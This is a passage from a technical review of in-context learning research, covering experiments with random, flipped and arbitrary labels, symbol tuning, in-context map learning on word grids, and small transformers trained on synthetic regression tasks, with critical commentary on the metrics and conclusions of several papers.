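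Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, measured the log-probability of the correct label as well as accuracy. Log-probability can reveal changes that accuracy doesn't, since the model still gives the same answer when that label's probability falls from 0.95 to 0.6. LLaMA-2 70B did worse with random labels on all nine of their datasets. They also point out that the harm grows with prompt length, and that Min and colleagues mostly used 16 demonstrations.

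*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (Wang, Tse and Zhu, 2025) tested seven much smaller models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on 16 datasets adapted from Min and colleagues. The models' scores also varied clearly with the share of correct labels, and adding demonstrations lowered their scores when at most a quarter of the labels were correct.

### Flipping the labels step by step

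In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Wei, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023) used demonstrations that contradicted the semantic prior. They tested five model families: OpenAI's GPT-3, InstructGPT and Codex, and Google's PaLM and Flan-PaLM. The six datasets in this experiment had two classes each, and each prompt contained 16 demonstrations per class, or 32 in all. The tasks included classifying the sentiment of film reviews, detecting hate speech and recognising duplicate questions.

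The experiment used 100 test items per dataset, each with a different set of demonstrations. The share of demonstration labels that were flipped increased from none to all, while the labels of the test items stayed the same. When 50% are flipped, the demonstration labels are effectively random.

The test labels are not flipped, so a model that follows the flipped demonstrations gets a low score. The table shows the scores that different behaviours would produce with fully flipped demonstrations, for a hypothetical model that is 90% accurate with normal labels on a balanced test set.

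| Behaviour | Matches the true label | Matches the flipped label |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the flipped labels | 90% | 10% |
| Guesses, or always writes the same label | 50% | 50% |
| Follows the flipped labels on half the items | 50% | 50% |
| Follows the flipped labels on every item | 10% | 90% |
| Never writes either label | 0% | 0% |

A score of 50% can therefore mean partial override or confusion, and only a score well below 50% shows that the demonstrations have overridden the prior. Guessing on 100 items has a standard error of 5 points, so 45% on a single dataset is weak evidence of override. For an average over six such datasets, the standard error is about 2 points.

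This way of scoring can misread the case in the last row of the table. Wei and colleagues note that models, particularly small ones, occasionally write something other than a label, such as an answer to one of the questions in the duplicate-question task. When outputs are scored against the true labels, this lowers the score just as following the flipped labels would. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) instead flips the test labels as well, so success means scoring above 50% and irrelevant outputs count as failures. Reporting the shares of outputs that match the true label, the flipped label and neither would remove the ambiguity.

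### Results on large and instruction-tuned models

The InstructGPT model text-davinci-002 averaged 90.3% across the datasets with correct labels and 22.5% with all labels flipped. If it judged the inputs as accurately as before, following the flipped labels on every item would have given 9.7%, and a score of 22.5% corresponds to following them on about 84% of items. PaLM reached a low of 31%. The GPT-3 models, even the largest, fell only to about chance.

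Wei and colleagues conclude that the ability to override semantic priors emerges with scale. The GPT-3 results support this only weakly. On two of the six datasets, the largest GPT-3 model was at chance even with correct labels, so it had no above-chance accuracy for flipped labels to reverse. On another dataset, which asks whether a sentence is subjective or objective, small models also followed the flipped labels. OpenAI had not published the sizes of its InstructGPT and Codex models, so only PaLM allows a clean comparison between large models that differ in size alone.

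Flan-PaLM is PaLM after *instruction tuning*, further training on tasks phrased as instructions. No Flan-PaLM model's accuracy fell below chance when all labels were flipped, and at every size Flan-PaLM's predictions followed the labels' usual meanings more than PaLM's did. Because the two families share the same base models, this is good evidence that the tuning strengthened the prior. It doesn't show that all instruction tuning has this effect, since OpenAI had also trained text-davinci-002 to follow instructions.

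Kossen and colleagues found that models with as few as 7 billion weights also moved towards the flipped labels, and they dispute the claim that small models don't change their predictions. But the models remained less certain of flipped labels than of normal ones, and this gap levelled off instead of closing as demonstrations were added up to the maximum prompt length. Telling the model that the labels were flipped helped at first but made no difference once there were many demonstrations.

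An ideal Bayesian solver would not level off so early. Suppose it starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 against swapped labels, and under the usual meanings it gives each demonstration's true label a probability of 0.95. Each flipped demonstration then favours the swap by 0.95 to 0.05, or 19 to 1. Three of them favour it by $19^3 = 6{,}859$ to 1, which outweighs the initial odds. The persistent uncertainty suggests that models don't weigh demonstrations as this solver would. Their sensitivity to order also suggests this. When Kossen and colleagues gave models equal numbers of normal and flipped demonstrations, their predictions favoured whichever kind came last.

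### The "semantic override rate"

In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) tested whether few-shot prompts can override the meanings of labels in open models of 1 to 12 billion weights. The tests covered eight models and eight datasets, with up to eight demonstrations per prompt. Krishna Kumar concluded "decisively no", mainly because the "semantic override rate" was exactly zero in every condition.

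If $y^*$ is the true label, $\phi(y^*)$ the flipped label and $f(x)$ the model's prediction, the paper defines this rate as

$$P\big[f(x) = y^* \ \text{and}\ f(x) = \phi(y^*)\big].$$

This rate is always zero because an override requires one prediction to equal both $y^*$ and $\phi(y^*)$, which always differ when every label is flipped. For a positive review, the model would have to answer both "POS" and "NEG". A model that ignored the demonstrations, one that followed them perfectly and one that guessed would all score zero, so the rate cannot distinguish them. The abstract describes the rate as "correctness under flipped semantics". That would be a sensible measure, but it is the same as agreement with the flipped labels, which Krishna Kumar reports separately.

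With eight flipped demonstrations, LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct's agreement with the flipped labels was 51.6% on IMDB and 52.6% on SST-2, both film-review datasets. Its accuracy was therefore 48.4% and 47.4%, since there are only two labels and the analysis drops outputs that match neither. These scores are close to chance, so they don't show an override. They don't show a rigid prior either, because the demonstrations greatly increased agreement with the flipped labels on SST-2. Without demonstrations the model was 90.4% accurate there, so it agreed with the flipped labels on only about 10% of items.

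Results for other models, in the paper's appendix, contradict its conclusion more directly. The table gives accuracy against the true labels on SST-2, in per cent:

| Model | No demonstrations | 8 correct | 1 flipped | 2 flipped | 4 flipped | 8 flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, base | 90.5 | 91.9 | 78.5 | 83.4 | 66.4 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, instruct | 90.4 | 92.5 | 86.6 | 76.4 | 68.6 | 47.4 |
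| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 78.3 | 64.7 | 52.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B, instruct | 89.6 | 93.1 | 90.1 | 85.0 | 73.0 | 63.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B, instruct | 94.1 | 90.7 | 87.0 | 87.9 | 84.8 | 81.6 |

With eight flipped demonstrations, the 8-billion-parameter base LLaMA model matched the flipped labels on 62.6% of items, a partial override. All five models were still losing accuracy between four and eight demonstrations, and Wei and colleagues used 32, so the experiment used too few to establish what few-shot prompts cannot do.

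A low score with flipped labels still needs to be compared with the zero-shot baseline. Gemma-3-1B scored 35.9% on a hate speech dataset with eight flipped demonstrations and 30.2% with none, so the low score alone is not evidence that it followed the flipped labels.

The four-class news dataset gives the paper better support. The demonstrations moved each label one place round a cycle, so that world news became "sports", sports became "business", and so on. This disrupted the old mapping without establishing the new one. LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the shifted label for 20.8% of articles, below the 25% expected from guessing, the true label for 43.9%, and one of the other two labels for the remaining 35.3%.

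The wording of the prompts may also have made the models less likely to follow the flipped labels. Each prompt began with an instruction, such as to classify a review's sentiment as POS or NEG, and the flipped demonstrations contradicted it. A model trained to follow instructions could reasonably treat the demonstrations as mistakes. The instruction-tuned LLaMA kept to the true labels more than the base model did on both film-review datasets, as Flan-PaLM did compared with PaLM. On one paraphrase dataset, however, the base LLaMA kept to them more.

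### Flipped labels in more recent work

Wang and colleagues also flipped labels, in both the demonstrations and the test set, and report that all seven of their small models learned the flipped tasks. They base this on scores being higher than with no demonstrations, but showing that the models learned requires comparing their scores with chance. In a two-class task, a model that is 80% accurate with normal labels starts at 20% against flipped labels, so demonstrations that only made its answers random would raise its score by 30 points, to 50%.

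*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports that a model adopted flipped labels on financial sentiment, a task with three classes, but needed substantially more demonstrations than it did to adopt a persona from examples. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) flipped "Yes" and "No" on Navigate, a task of deciding whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point. Prompting alone did very badly, and fine-tuning, which changes the weights, did significantly better. Results on Navigate are harder to interpret than results on film reviews because the model has to work out the route as well as swap the answer.

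Published flipped-label tests of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, are hard to find. In the main experiments above, the models give a label almost immediately. A reasoning model could write down that the labels appear to be swapped, classify the review as usual and then swap its answer, which should make the test much easier. Results from text-davinci-002 and PaLM, both from 2022, are therefore a poor guide to how current models would do.

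### What passing and failing prove

A model can pass a two-class flipped-label test by judging sentiment as it learned to in training and then writing the opposite label, so it needs only 1 bit from the prompt, which is whether the labels are flipped. The high scores suggest that models do this, because 32 reviews are far too few for a network to learn sentiment analysis from scratch.

Passing the flipped-label test rules out pure task recognition as Pan and colleagues define it, where the pairing of inputs and labels makes no difference. With 16 demonstrations per class, flipping all the labels keeps the inputs and the number of each label the same, and changes only which label goes with which input. Any reliable drop in the score, even to a level above 50%, therefore shows that the pairing matters. A score below chance also shows that the model follows the new pairing more often than the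 old one.

A model could pass a flipped-label test through item recall. SST-2 is a public dataset, and a model that remembers a review's label can flip it as easily as one it has just worked out. A model could also pass through component reuse, since ordinary text gives it plenty of practice with opposites.

Failure is harder to interpret. The model may be unable to do the task even with correct labels, or it may treat the demonstrations as errors. It may also be able to learn a new mapping but not one that contradicts its prior. Wei and colleagues tested text-curie-001, a mid-sized InstructGPT model, on film reviews. It followed the demonstrations 74 percentage points more often when they used the meaningless labels "foo" and "bar" than when they used the real labels flipped.

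Kossen and colleagues also ran a test in which models had to learn what the labels meant from the prompt, rather than just swap labels they already knew. They took private messages between two of the paper's authors and had models identify who wrote each one. The messages could not have been in the training data, and the models had no stored link between either writer's style and a label. All the models except Falcon-7B-Instruct did better than guessing, and the LLaMA-2 models improved with more demonstrations. The models could still use general features of style learned in training, such as punctuation or sentence length, but only the demonstrations could show which features belonged to which author.

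## Labels and words given arbitrary new meanings

Flipped labels contradict a model's semantic prior, so a model that fails the test may be treating them as mistakes. Labels with no connection to the task avoid this conflict. In the film prompt, an experimenter could tag complaints as "foo" and praise as "bar". Nothing in training connects "foo" with complaints, so the model has to get that link from the demonstrations, even if it recognises the task as sentiment classification.

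### "Foo" and "bar" instead of "negative" and "positive"

Wei and colleagues ran this test on the same model families as their flipped-label test. They used seven datasets, including TREC, whose six question types they relabeled Foo, Bar, Iff, Roc, Ket and Dal. Most prompts had 16 demonstrations per class, with only "Input" and "Output" marking the parts of each.

Replacing ordinary labels with foo and bar reduced accuracy slightly in large models and much more in small ones. The largest GPT-3 model was an exception, losing more accuracy than the smaller GPT-3 models on many tasks.

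Size mattered most on the harder tasks. With eight demonstrations per class, the PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion weights were near chance on RTE, while the model with 540 billion was well above it. The two smaller Codex models were near chance on both RTE and a hate speech dataset, while the largest scored over 80% on each. On four other datasets, including film reviews, even small models could beat chance with few demonstrations. Wei and colleagues conclude that for some tasks, the ability to learn new labels emerges with scale. But a model that can't judge whether one sentence follows from another will fail RTE whatever the labels are, so the improvement with size may partly reflect the difficulty of RTE.

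In the three model families tested with varying numbers of demonstrations, adding more helped large models more than small ones. The largest Codex model did about as well with numbers, letters or names of fruit as labels, and swapping which label stood for which class made no consistent difference. Kossen and colleagues likewise found that models learned "A" for negative and "B" for positive about as easily as the reverse. Both mappings took more demonstrations to learn than the ordinary labels, but fewer than the ordinary labels with their meanings flipped.

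Instruction tuning mostly helped PaLM learn the arbitrary labels foo and bar, although it made PaLM worse at following flipped labels. The 8-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM averaged 9.6 points more than PaLM of the same size, but it scored 23 points lower on the dataset of subjective and objective sentences. With only one demonstration per class, Flan-PaLM scored close to 0% on most datasets. Guessing between the two labels would score about 50%, so Flan-PaLM was probably writing something other than foo or bar.

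### Correct, random and abstract labels

Pan and colleagues put new labels and random labels into one experiment, to measure task recognition and task learning separately. They compared three conditions:

- Correct labels, with a prompt in ordinary language. The model can recognise the task and also learn from the pairs.
- Labels drawn at random from the task's usual set, with the same prompt. The pairs carry no information, so a score above chance has to come from task recognition.
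- Abstract labels (numbers, letters or symbols), with a minimal prompt that doesn't describe the task. Only the pairs can show which label goes with which class.

Even abstract labels can have associations from pretraining. Pan and colleagues found that models associate "0" with negative, so they reassigned the labels to classes for every test item.

GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models, with 350 million to 175 billion weights, were tested on 16 classification datasets. With random labels, average accuracy stayed roughly flat as the models grew and as the number of demonstrations rose to 32. The smallest models already beat chance with eight demonstrations, by about 10 points for GPT-3 and 5 for OPT.

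With abstract labels, small models scored about the same regardless of the number of demonstrations, and mostly worse than with random labels. Larger models' scores rose with both model size and the number of demonstrations. With 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 model and the 66-billion-parameter OPT model scored as well with abstract labels as with correct ones. The 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model also improved, but still scored lower than it did with correct labels. The gains were larger for sentiment tasks than for tasks like RTE.

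Pan and colleagues conclude that even small models can recognise tasks and that this ability doesn't grow much with scale, whereas task learning does. The claim about task learning is well supported. The flat scores with random labels are weaker evidence about recognition, because a model that learns from pairs will also learn from wrong ones. A larger model could be better at recognising the task but lose that benefit by learning from the random labels. The abstract condition changes the wording of the prompt as well as the labels, so the labels alone may not explain its gap from the correct condition.

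The two papers report conflicting results for the largest GPT-3 model, which performed poorly with the labels "foo" and "bar" in Wei and colleagues' test. The papers used different datasets and labels, and neither shows which difference matters.

### Training models on arbitrary labels

A model that fails with new labels could be unable to learn which label goes with which input, or it could just not be treating an odd symbol as a label. Google researchers explored this in *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* by fine-tuning Flan-PaLM models on 22 public classification datasets with new labels. Each training prompt had 2 to 10 demonstrations per class and no instruction, and its labels came from a pool of about 30,000 integers, character strings and words.

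They then tested the models on 11 datasets that were not used in this training or in the earlier instruction tuning. The prompts had four demonstrations per class and used symbols that had not appeared as labels during symbol tuning. The table shows average accuracy (%) before and after symbol tuning. The arbitrary-label prompts had no instruction, and the flipped-label test used only the two-class datasets.

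| Flan-PaLM model | Arbitrary labels, before | Arbitrary labels, after | Flipped labels, before | Flipped labels, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights | 44.2 | 52.8 | 26.5 | 53.0 |
| 62 billion | 50.5 | 60.3 | 23.8 | 57.5 |
| 62 billion, longer pretraining | 51.0 | 62.1 | 27.3 | 62.3 |
| 540 billion | 58.1 | 63.6 | 20.7 | 54.7 |
| Random guessing | 42.4 | 42.4 | 50 | 50 |

This experiment flipped the test labels too, so a model that always follows the flipped labels scores 100%, and a high score means the opposite of what it meant in the test by Wei and colleagues. The largest Flan-PaLM model scored 20.7%, so it mostly kept to the usual meanings, whereas text-davinci-002, which scored 22.5% in the earlier test, mostly followed the flipped ones.

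Symbol tuning raised average flipped-label scores by 26 to 35 points, to slightly above chance. According to the paper, these averages are not significantly better than guessing, although the tuned models did clearly better than chance on some datasets. The averages therefore show that the labels' usual meanings lost much of their influence, but not that the models reliably adopted the new ones.

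More training alone does not explain the gains with arbitrary labels. When the researchers continued ordinary instruction tuning for the same number of steps, scores with arbitrary labels rose by only 1 to 4 points. Most of the improvement from symbol tuning came within the first 1,000 to 2,000 steps, compared with 21,000 to 60,000 steps for the original instruction tuning. The models may have already been able to learn from input-label pairs and mainly needed to start treating any symbol as a label. After symbol tuning, the smallest model scored 6.3 points lower on prompts with ordinary labels and instructions.

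Symbol tuning also improved the models' accuracy at operations on lists of numbers, such as removing the last element, when the prompt gave four examples. The smallest model's accuracy rose from 19.2% to 37.4% and the largest model's from 69.5% to 73.1%. The tuning data contained no such operations, so the models seem to have become better at using demonstrations in general. However, a symbol-tuned model has already been trained to learn arbitrary labels, so it needs the prompt only to learn which label means what.

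### Known categories under new labels

A model can still use its prior knowledge of the classes when their labels are new. If it can already tell complaints from praise, the film prompt with foo and bar needs to supply only 1 bit, enough to show which label goes with which class. If it can already tell TREC's six classes apart, a prompt with new labels for them needs to supply about 9.5 bits.

Without an instruction, the model must also work out which distinction the labels follow. The reviews tagged "foo" might be the complaints, the short ones or the ones about comedies. If 1,000 familiar distinctions were equally likely, choosing among them would take another 10 bits. The symbol-tuning results suggest that this step is hard for models. With arbitrary labels, the largest Flan-PaLM model scored 58.1% without an instruction and 70.7% with one, and the gap remained after symbol tuning (63.6%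 and 80.0%). But the model may have learned the distinction in training. In Xie and colleagues' account, the prompt selects a concept that the model already has.

Success with new labels, like success with flipped labels, rules out task recognition in Pan and colleagues' strict sense, but not item recall, because a model could recall the label "negative" and translate it into "foo". It also doesn't show that the model learned anything about sentiment from the prompt.

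Wei and colleagues tested how much their models relied on the meaning of the inputs. They kept foo and bar as the labels and replaced a growing share of the words in each prompt's inputs with other words from the same prompt. Small models generally fell to chance when 25 to 50% of the words had been replaced, and large models at 75 to 100%. With every word replaced, even the largest models did no better than chance on almost all datasets. A substitution cipher, which replaces words or letters according to a fixed key, applies the same idea to whole texts.

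Wei and colleagues could not explain why TREC was the exception. The reason may be that TREC questions often open with the same few words. If each word had the same replacement throughout a prompt, the replacement for "who" would still mark questions about people. A model could then learn the link from the demonstrations without identifying the original word. Film reviews share fewer words that indicate the label, so 32 of them would give a model much less evidence.

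### Bare numbers and private messages

Wei and colleagues also replaced the texts with lists of numbers, so that no familiar category of text could help. Each test item had its own hidden rule, built in these steps:

1. Draw a list of $N$ random integers $a$ as coefficients, and another list $p$ as a pivot point.
2. Multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results to get a threshold, $t = a \cdot p$.
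3. Draw random points $x$ with coordinates between 1 and 1,000, until 16 have $a \cdot x > t$ and 16 have $a \cdot x \le t$.
4. Label the two groups foo and bar, and ask the model to label a new point.

For example, with two dimensions, coefficients (2, 5) and pivot (10, 4), the threshold is 2 × 10 + 5 × 4 = 40. The point (3, 9) gives 51 and is labeled foo, while (12, 2) gives 34 and is labeled bar. The prompt contains only the points and their labels.

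With 16 dimensions, the largest Codex model scored about 69%, 19 points above guessing, and the smaller ones scored at most 9 points above guessing. Wei and colleagues report that the largest model could do the task with up to 64 dimensions. PaLM models of all sizes could do it with up to 8 dimensions, the most that fitted in their prompts, and size made little difference. None of the models beat a support vector machine, a standard classification algorithm, trained on the same points.

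The evidence that model size has an effect is weak. Each score is based on only 100 test items, so the gap of about 10 points between the largest Codex model and the next best could be due to chance. The PaLM models, which differ only in size, showed no clear effect.

Recall of specific items can't explain success, because the rules and points are random, but a cruder rule could explain much of it. The published procedure draws the coefficients with the same random-integer function as the points. If it also uses the same range, all the coefficients are positive and larger numbers tend to mean foo. With many dimensions, the plain sum of a point's coordinates would then have a correlation of about 0.87 with the weighted sum. A solver that ignored the coefficients and compared plain sums would be right about 83% of the time when the threshold is near the middle. The model's score of 69% is therefore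 no evidence that it learned the coefficients. It may have learned only that large numbers go with one label, which is again a familiar category with a new name. Drawing both positive and negative coefficients would remove this shortcut.

Kossen and colleagues used private messages, which also exclude item recall and keep the test in ordinary language. They took the last 151 messages that two of them had exchanged on Slack, a workplace chat service, and removed 42, such as links and meeting notes. This left 58 messages from one author and 51 from the other. Always naming the more frequent author would be right 53% of the time.

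Kossen and colleagues have not released the dataset, partly for privacy and partly because future models might train on it. Their paper prints six of the messages, including "No problem!", which offers few clues to its author. They accept that a model may have a general idea of authorship identification. The models may also not have relied on writing style alone. The messages come from one continuing conversation, and consecutive messages from one author count as separate items, so a model could sometimes name the right author by finding a demonstration on the same subject.

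### Familiar words on an invented map

In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave a new role to every word in the prompt, not just the labels. They placed common words such as "apple", "sand" and "math" at random on a hidden grid. A random walk moved from each word to one directly above, below or beside it, and the prompt listed the words in the order visited. The model had to predict a word that could come next.

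Learning how words are arranged on a grid requires far more information from the prompt than learning new labels does. There are 16! ways to place 16 words on a 4-by-4 grid. Rotating or reflecting the grid doesn't change which words are neighbours, so there are $16!/8$ different maps. A solver that already knew the words and the shape of the grid would still need about 41 bits to identify the right one.

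Park and colleagues measured accuracy as the total probability the model gave to valid next words. If "car" lies between "apple" and "bird" and the walk has just reached "car", accuracy is the probability of "apple" plus that of "bird". With enough context, Llama-3.1-8B became accurate on grids, rings and hexagonal lattices.

They also examined the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers that it computes for each word. As the walk grew longer, the average representations of neighbouring words moved closer together, and a two-dimensional plot of them came to resemble the grid. They measured this with the Dirichlet energy,

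$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2,$$

where $h_i$ is the average representation of word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbours have similar representations, and it reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly.

The semantic prior persisted. When the days of the week were placed on a ring in a scrambled order, the two strongest directions of variation in the model's representations still showed the normal weekly order, and the next two showed the new one. The model nevertheless followed the new order when it had enough context.

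A model could do well on this task without learning a map, by finding an earlier visit to the current word and copying what came next. Park and colleagues estimated how a perfect copier would do. If the visited words are random draws from $n$ words, the chance that a given word has appeared in a context of length $l$ is

$$1 - \left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^l.$$

For 25 words and a context of 50, the formula gives 0.87. The model's accuracy rose slowly at first and then quickly, which neither this formula nor a version requiring two earlier occurrences predicts. But a real copying mechanism makes mistakes, as the random-token tests showed, and may become reliable only after many occurrences. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), which repeats the task with 9 and 16 nouns, also marks the points at which copying an earlier successor becomes possible.

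The change in the representations is not conclusive either. In a random walk, the word before "car" is always one of its neighbours. If the model mixes some information from each word into the next, the average representation of "car" will move towards those of its neighbours, even if it never uses the resulting geometry.

### Continuing a walk and using the map

Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, tested whether models could use such a map for anything else. They began with four open models, three from Google's Gemma 3 series and OLMo-2-13B. They arranged 16 or 25 words on grids or lines. For lines, the prompt listed random pairs of neighbouring words instead of a walk.

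The models reliably continued the walk with a valid word when it was the beginning of their own reply. They did much worse when the same kind of walk was in the user's message and they had to answer in a new turn, even though their representations matched the hidden map about equally well in both cases.

In a harder task, the prompt gave the walk and then examples of a rule, such as mapping each word to the one two steps below it, and the model had to apply the rule to a new word. A model can continue a walk using only a list of each word's neighbours, but to apply the "two steps down" rule it has to combine those lists into a layout and work out the direction from the examples.

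The open models did poorly, scoring at best about 40% on the 4-by-4 grid for rules of one or two steps. Lepori and colleagues point out that naming a random neighbour would score 33% on that grid for the one-step rule. For the two-step rule, the prompt's six examples use 12 of the 16 words and the test word is a thirteenth, so guessing among the remaining three would also score 33%. A score of 40% is therefore weak evidence that the models used the map.

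When the prompt gave each word's coordinates explicitly, accuracy was usually much higher, and some models scored over 75% on the 4-by-4 grid, so the rule itself was not the main obstacle.

Lepori and colleagues then tested four reasoning models: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each prompt contained a walk of 1,500 words or 1,500 pairs of neighbours. All but Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the sequence well, especially on grids. Some also applied one-step and two-step rules fairly well on lines, but their accuracy on the rules collapsed on grids. A walk of 1,500 steps almost certainly crosses every link on a 25-word grid many times, so the prompts contained the information the models needed.

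Both Gemini models applied the rules almost perfectly when given the coordinates. They were also fairly good at recognising that a walk came from a 4-by-4 or 5-by-5 grid, although the grader accepted any description that mentioned the right grid, even if it put words in the wrong places. The main difficulty therefore seems to be working out where each word belongs and keeping that layout available for the next task. Telling the models the size of the grid, and that the examples mapped one position to another, improved their scores, but they still made mistakes.

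Written reasoning did not reliably help. Limiting Gemini 2.5 Pro to 128 tokens of reasoning often lowered its scores on both tasks, but turning reasoning off sometimes raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores substantially. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may be better at reconstructing the grid. The experiment still shows that accurate continuation is poor evidence that a model has learned a map it can use, because GPT-5 was far better at continuing a walk across a grid than at identifying which word lay two steps below another.

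## Transformers trained from scratch on synthetic functions

Nobody outside the companies that build large language models can list all the tasks in the models' training data, so an experimenter who invents a new map or set of labels can only argue that a model was not trained on it. Training a small transformer from scratch removes this doubt because the experimenter generates every training example. The experimenter can also work out how a solver that had memorised all the examples would answer.

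### Linear functions in 20 dimensions

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained transformers on numerical functions instead of text. In their main experiment, each task was a list of 20 numbers, $w$. The function multiplied each number in an input $x$ by the matching number in $w$ and added up the results, written $w \cdot x$. With two numbers instead of 20, the task (2, −1) turns the input (3, 1) into 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. They built each prompt in four steps:

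1. Draw the 20 entries of $w$ from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Draw the inputs $x_1, \dots, x_k$ and a new input $x_{\text{query}}$ in the same way.
3. List the pairs $(x_i,\; w \cdot x_i)$, followed by $x_{\text{query}}$.
4. Ask for $w \cdot x_{\text{query}}$.

The transformer had 9.5 million weights and received the numbers as vectors, not as digits in a text. It trained on 32 million prompts, each with a new $w$, and learned to predict every output from the pairs before it. Garg and colleagues then froze its weights, tested it on new functions and compared it with three standard methods:

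- Least squares finds the $w$ with the smallest total squared error on the examples. No method does better on this problem.
- Nearest neighbours averages the outputs of the few examples whose inputs are closest to the new one.
- Averaging multiplies each input by its output and takes the mean of the results as an estimate of $w$. With inputs of this kind the estimate is right in the long run, but it is poor when there are few examples.

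The squared error is divided by 20, so that always answering zero scores about 1. With 20 examples, least squares has 20 equations in 20 unknowns, so its error is 0. The transformer's error was 0.02 with 20 examples and 0.0006 with 40, and it also stayed close to least squares with fewer than 20. Nearest neighbours and averaging had much larger errors.

Item recall can't explain this, because the inputs in a prompt with 40 examples already contain 800 random numbers. But the model might have stored the weight vectors from training and picked whichever one fitted the prompt best. Garg and colleagues calculated that if the model always picked the closest of its 32 million training vectors to a new $w$, its average error would be 0.216, more than 200 times what it achieved with 40 examples. They also trained a transformer on only 10,000 weight vectors, with fresh inputs each time. Picking the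 closest of those vectors would give an error of 0.505, but this model did nearly as well on new functions as the original.

The calculation applies only to a model that uses one stored vector. A model could also combine 20 linearly independent stored vectors to produce any $w$, but it would have to solve for the 20 coefficients using the examples, which is the same regression problem.

### Other functions and unfamiliar inputs

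Garg and colleagues trained more transformers on three other families of functions. The first is sparse linear functions, in which only 3 of the 20 entries of $w$ are nonzero. The second is decision trees, which apply four tests in a row, each checking whether one entry of the input is positive, and output a number that depends on the results. The third is small neural networks with 100 hidden units. The errors below are scaled so that always answering zero gives an error of 1.

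| Functions | Examples in prompt | Transformer | Comparison methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse linear | 10 | 0.09 | Lasso, a regression method that favours sparse solutions: 0.08 |
| Decision trees | 100 | 0.12 | Greedy tree learning: 0.80; XGBoost, a standard tree-based method: 0.62 |
| Small neural networks | 100 | 0.17 | The same kind of network, trained on the examples: 0.17 |

The comparison on decision trees, where the transformer's result looks most impressive, favors the transformer. It had trained on a vast number of trees with the same depth that always split at zero, while the standard methods had to discover the splits. When Garg and colleagues gave those methods only the sign of each entry, their errors fell to 0.50 and 0.31. The transformer was still well ahead, but some of its remaining lead may also come from its training on this kind of tree, which left only the particular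 tree to be inferred from the prompt.

The transformer trained on small neural networks could also learn linear functions, although it had not been trained to do so. Its error with 100 examples was 0.01, compared with 0.003 for a neural network trained on the same examples.

Garg and colleagues also tested their main model on prompts that differed from its training data. In one test, each entry of the input had the same sign in all the examples, so the new input almost always lay in a different region. They describe the model as unaffected, but its error was 0.062 with 20 examples, about three times its error on ordinary prompts, and 0.004 with 40, about seven times. Still, a model that relied on nearby examples would have done much worse. When the inputs varied far more in some directions than in others, Garg and colleagues' model matched least squares for the first 10 examples and then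 stopped improving.

Changing the scale of the inputs increased the error most. With 40 examples, the error rose to 0.58 when the inputs were three times their usual size and to 0.30 when they were a third of it, whereas rescaling $w$ by the same factors left the error below 0.03. Least squares has no error at any of these scales. The model had therefore not learned a general method for linear regression, but a procedure that works like least squares on inputs of roughly the size it trained on.

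### Which estimator the model matches

Several methods can fit the same examples but give different predictions for a new input, so comparing predictions can show which method a transformer resembles. *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) made this comparison for linear functions in 8 dimensions. With fewer than 8 examples, many weight vectors fit perfectly. Least squares uses the shortest one, and the transformer's predictions matched the predictions from that vector. The squared difference between the transformer's predictions and those of least squares was below 0.01 for almost any number of examples. Nearest neighbours and a single step of gradient descent, which adjusts an estimate slightly to reduce its error, matched the transformer much less well.

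When the outputs are noisy, the best method is *ridge regression*, which fits the examples while pulling the estimated weights towards zero. The right amount of pull depends on the ratio of the noise variance to the variance of the weights. Akyürek and colleagues varied both, and each time the transformer most closely matched ridge regression with the right amount of pull. The transformer must have learned that amount in training. Garg and colleagues trained their model without noise, and it still matched ordinary least squares when they added noise to its prompts, even though ridge regression would have done better.

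The match also depended on the number of layers. On noiseless data, transformers with one layer best matched a single step of gradient descent, though not very closely. Those with two to four layers best matched ridge regression, and those with eight or more best matched least squares. Akyürek and colleagues also proved that a transformer's weights can be set to carry out one step of gradient descent, or to update a ridge solution with one new example, using a fixed number of layers for each step. The proof does not show that training produces such weights.

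### A fixed list of training tasks

In most of these experiments every training prompt had a new function, so training rewarded a general method. Web text contains a limited set of tasks, many repeated. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, examined what a transformer does when its training tasks are limited in this way. They drew $M$ weight vectors in 8 dimensions, $w^{(1)}, \dots, w^{(M)}$, from a normal distribution and used only these in training. Each prompt held up to 16 examples, with new inputs and new noise of variance $\sigma^2 = 0.25$. They then tested the transformer on the training tasks and on new weight vectors from the same distribution.

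The lowest possible training error comes from treating the list as complete. A solver that does this asks how well each training vector fits the prompt and averages the vectors accordingly:

$$\hat{w}_{\text{mem}} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}\, w^{(i)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}}, \qquad E_i = \sum_j \left(y_j - w^{(i)} \cdot x_j\right)^2.$$

$E_i$ is the total squared error of the $i$-th training vector on the examples, and a vector's weight in the average shrinks exponentially as its error grows. This memorising estimator is the purest form of the Bayesian account of in-context learning, because it uses the prompt only to select among known tasks.

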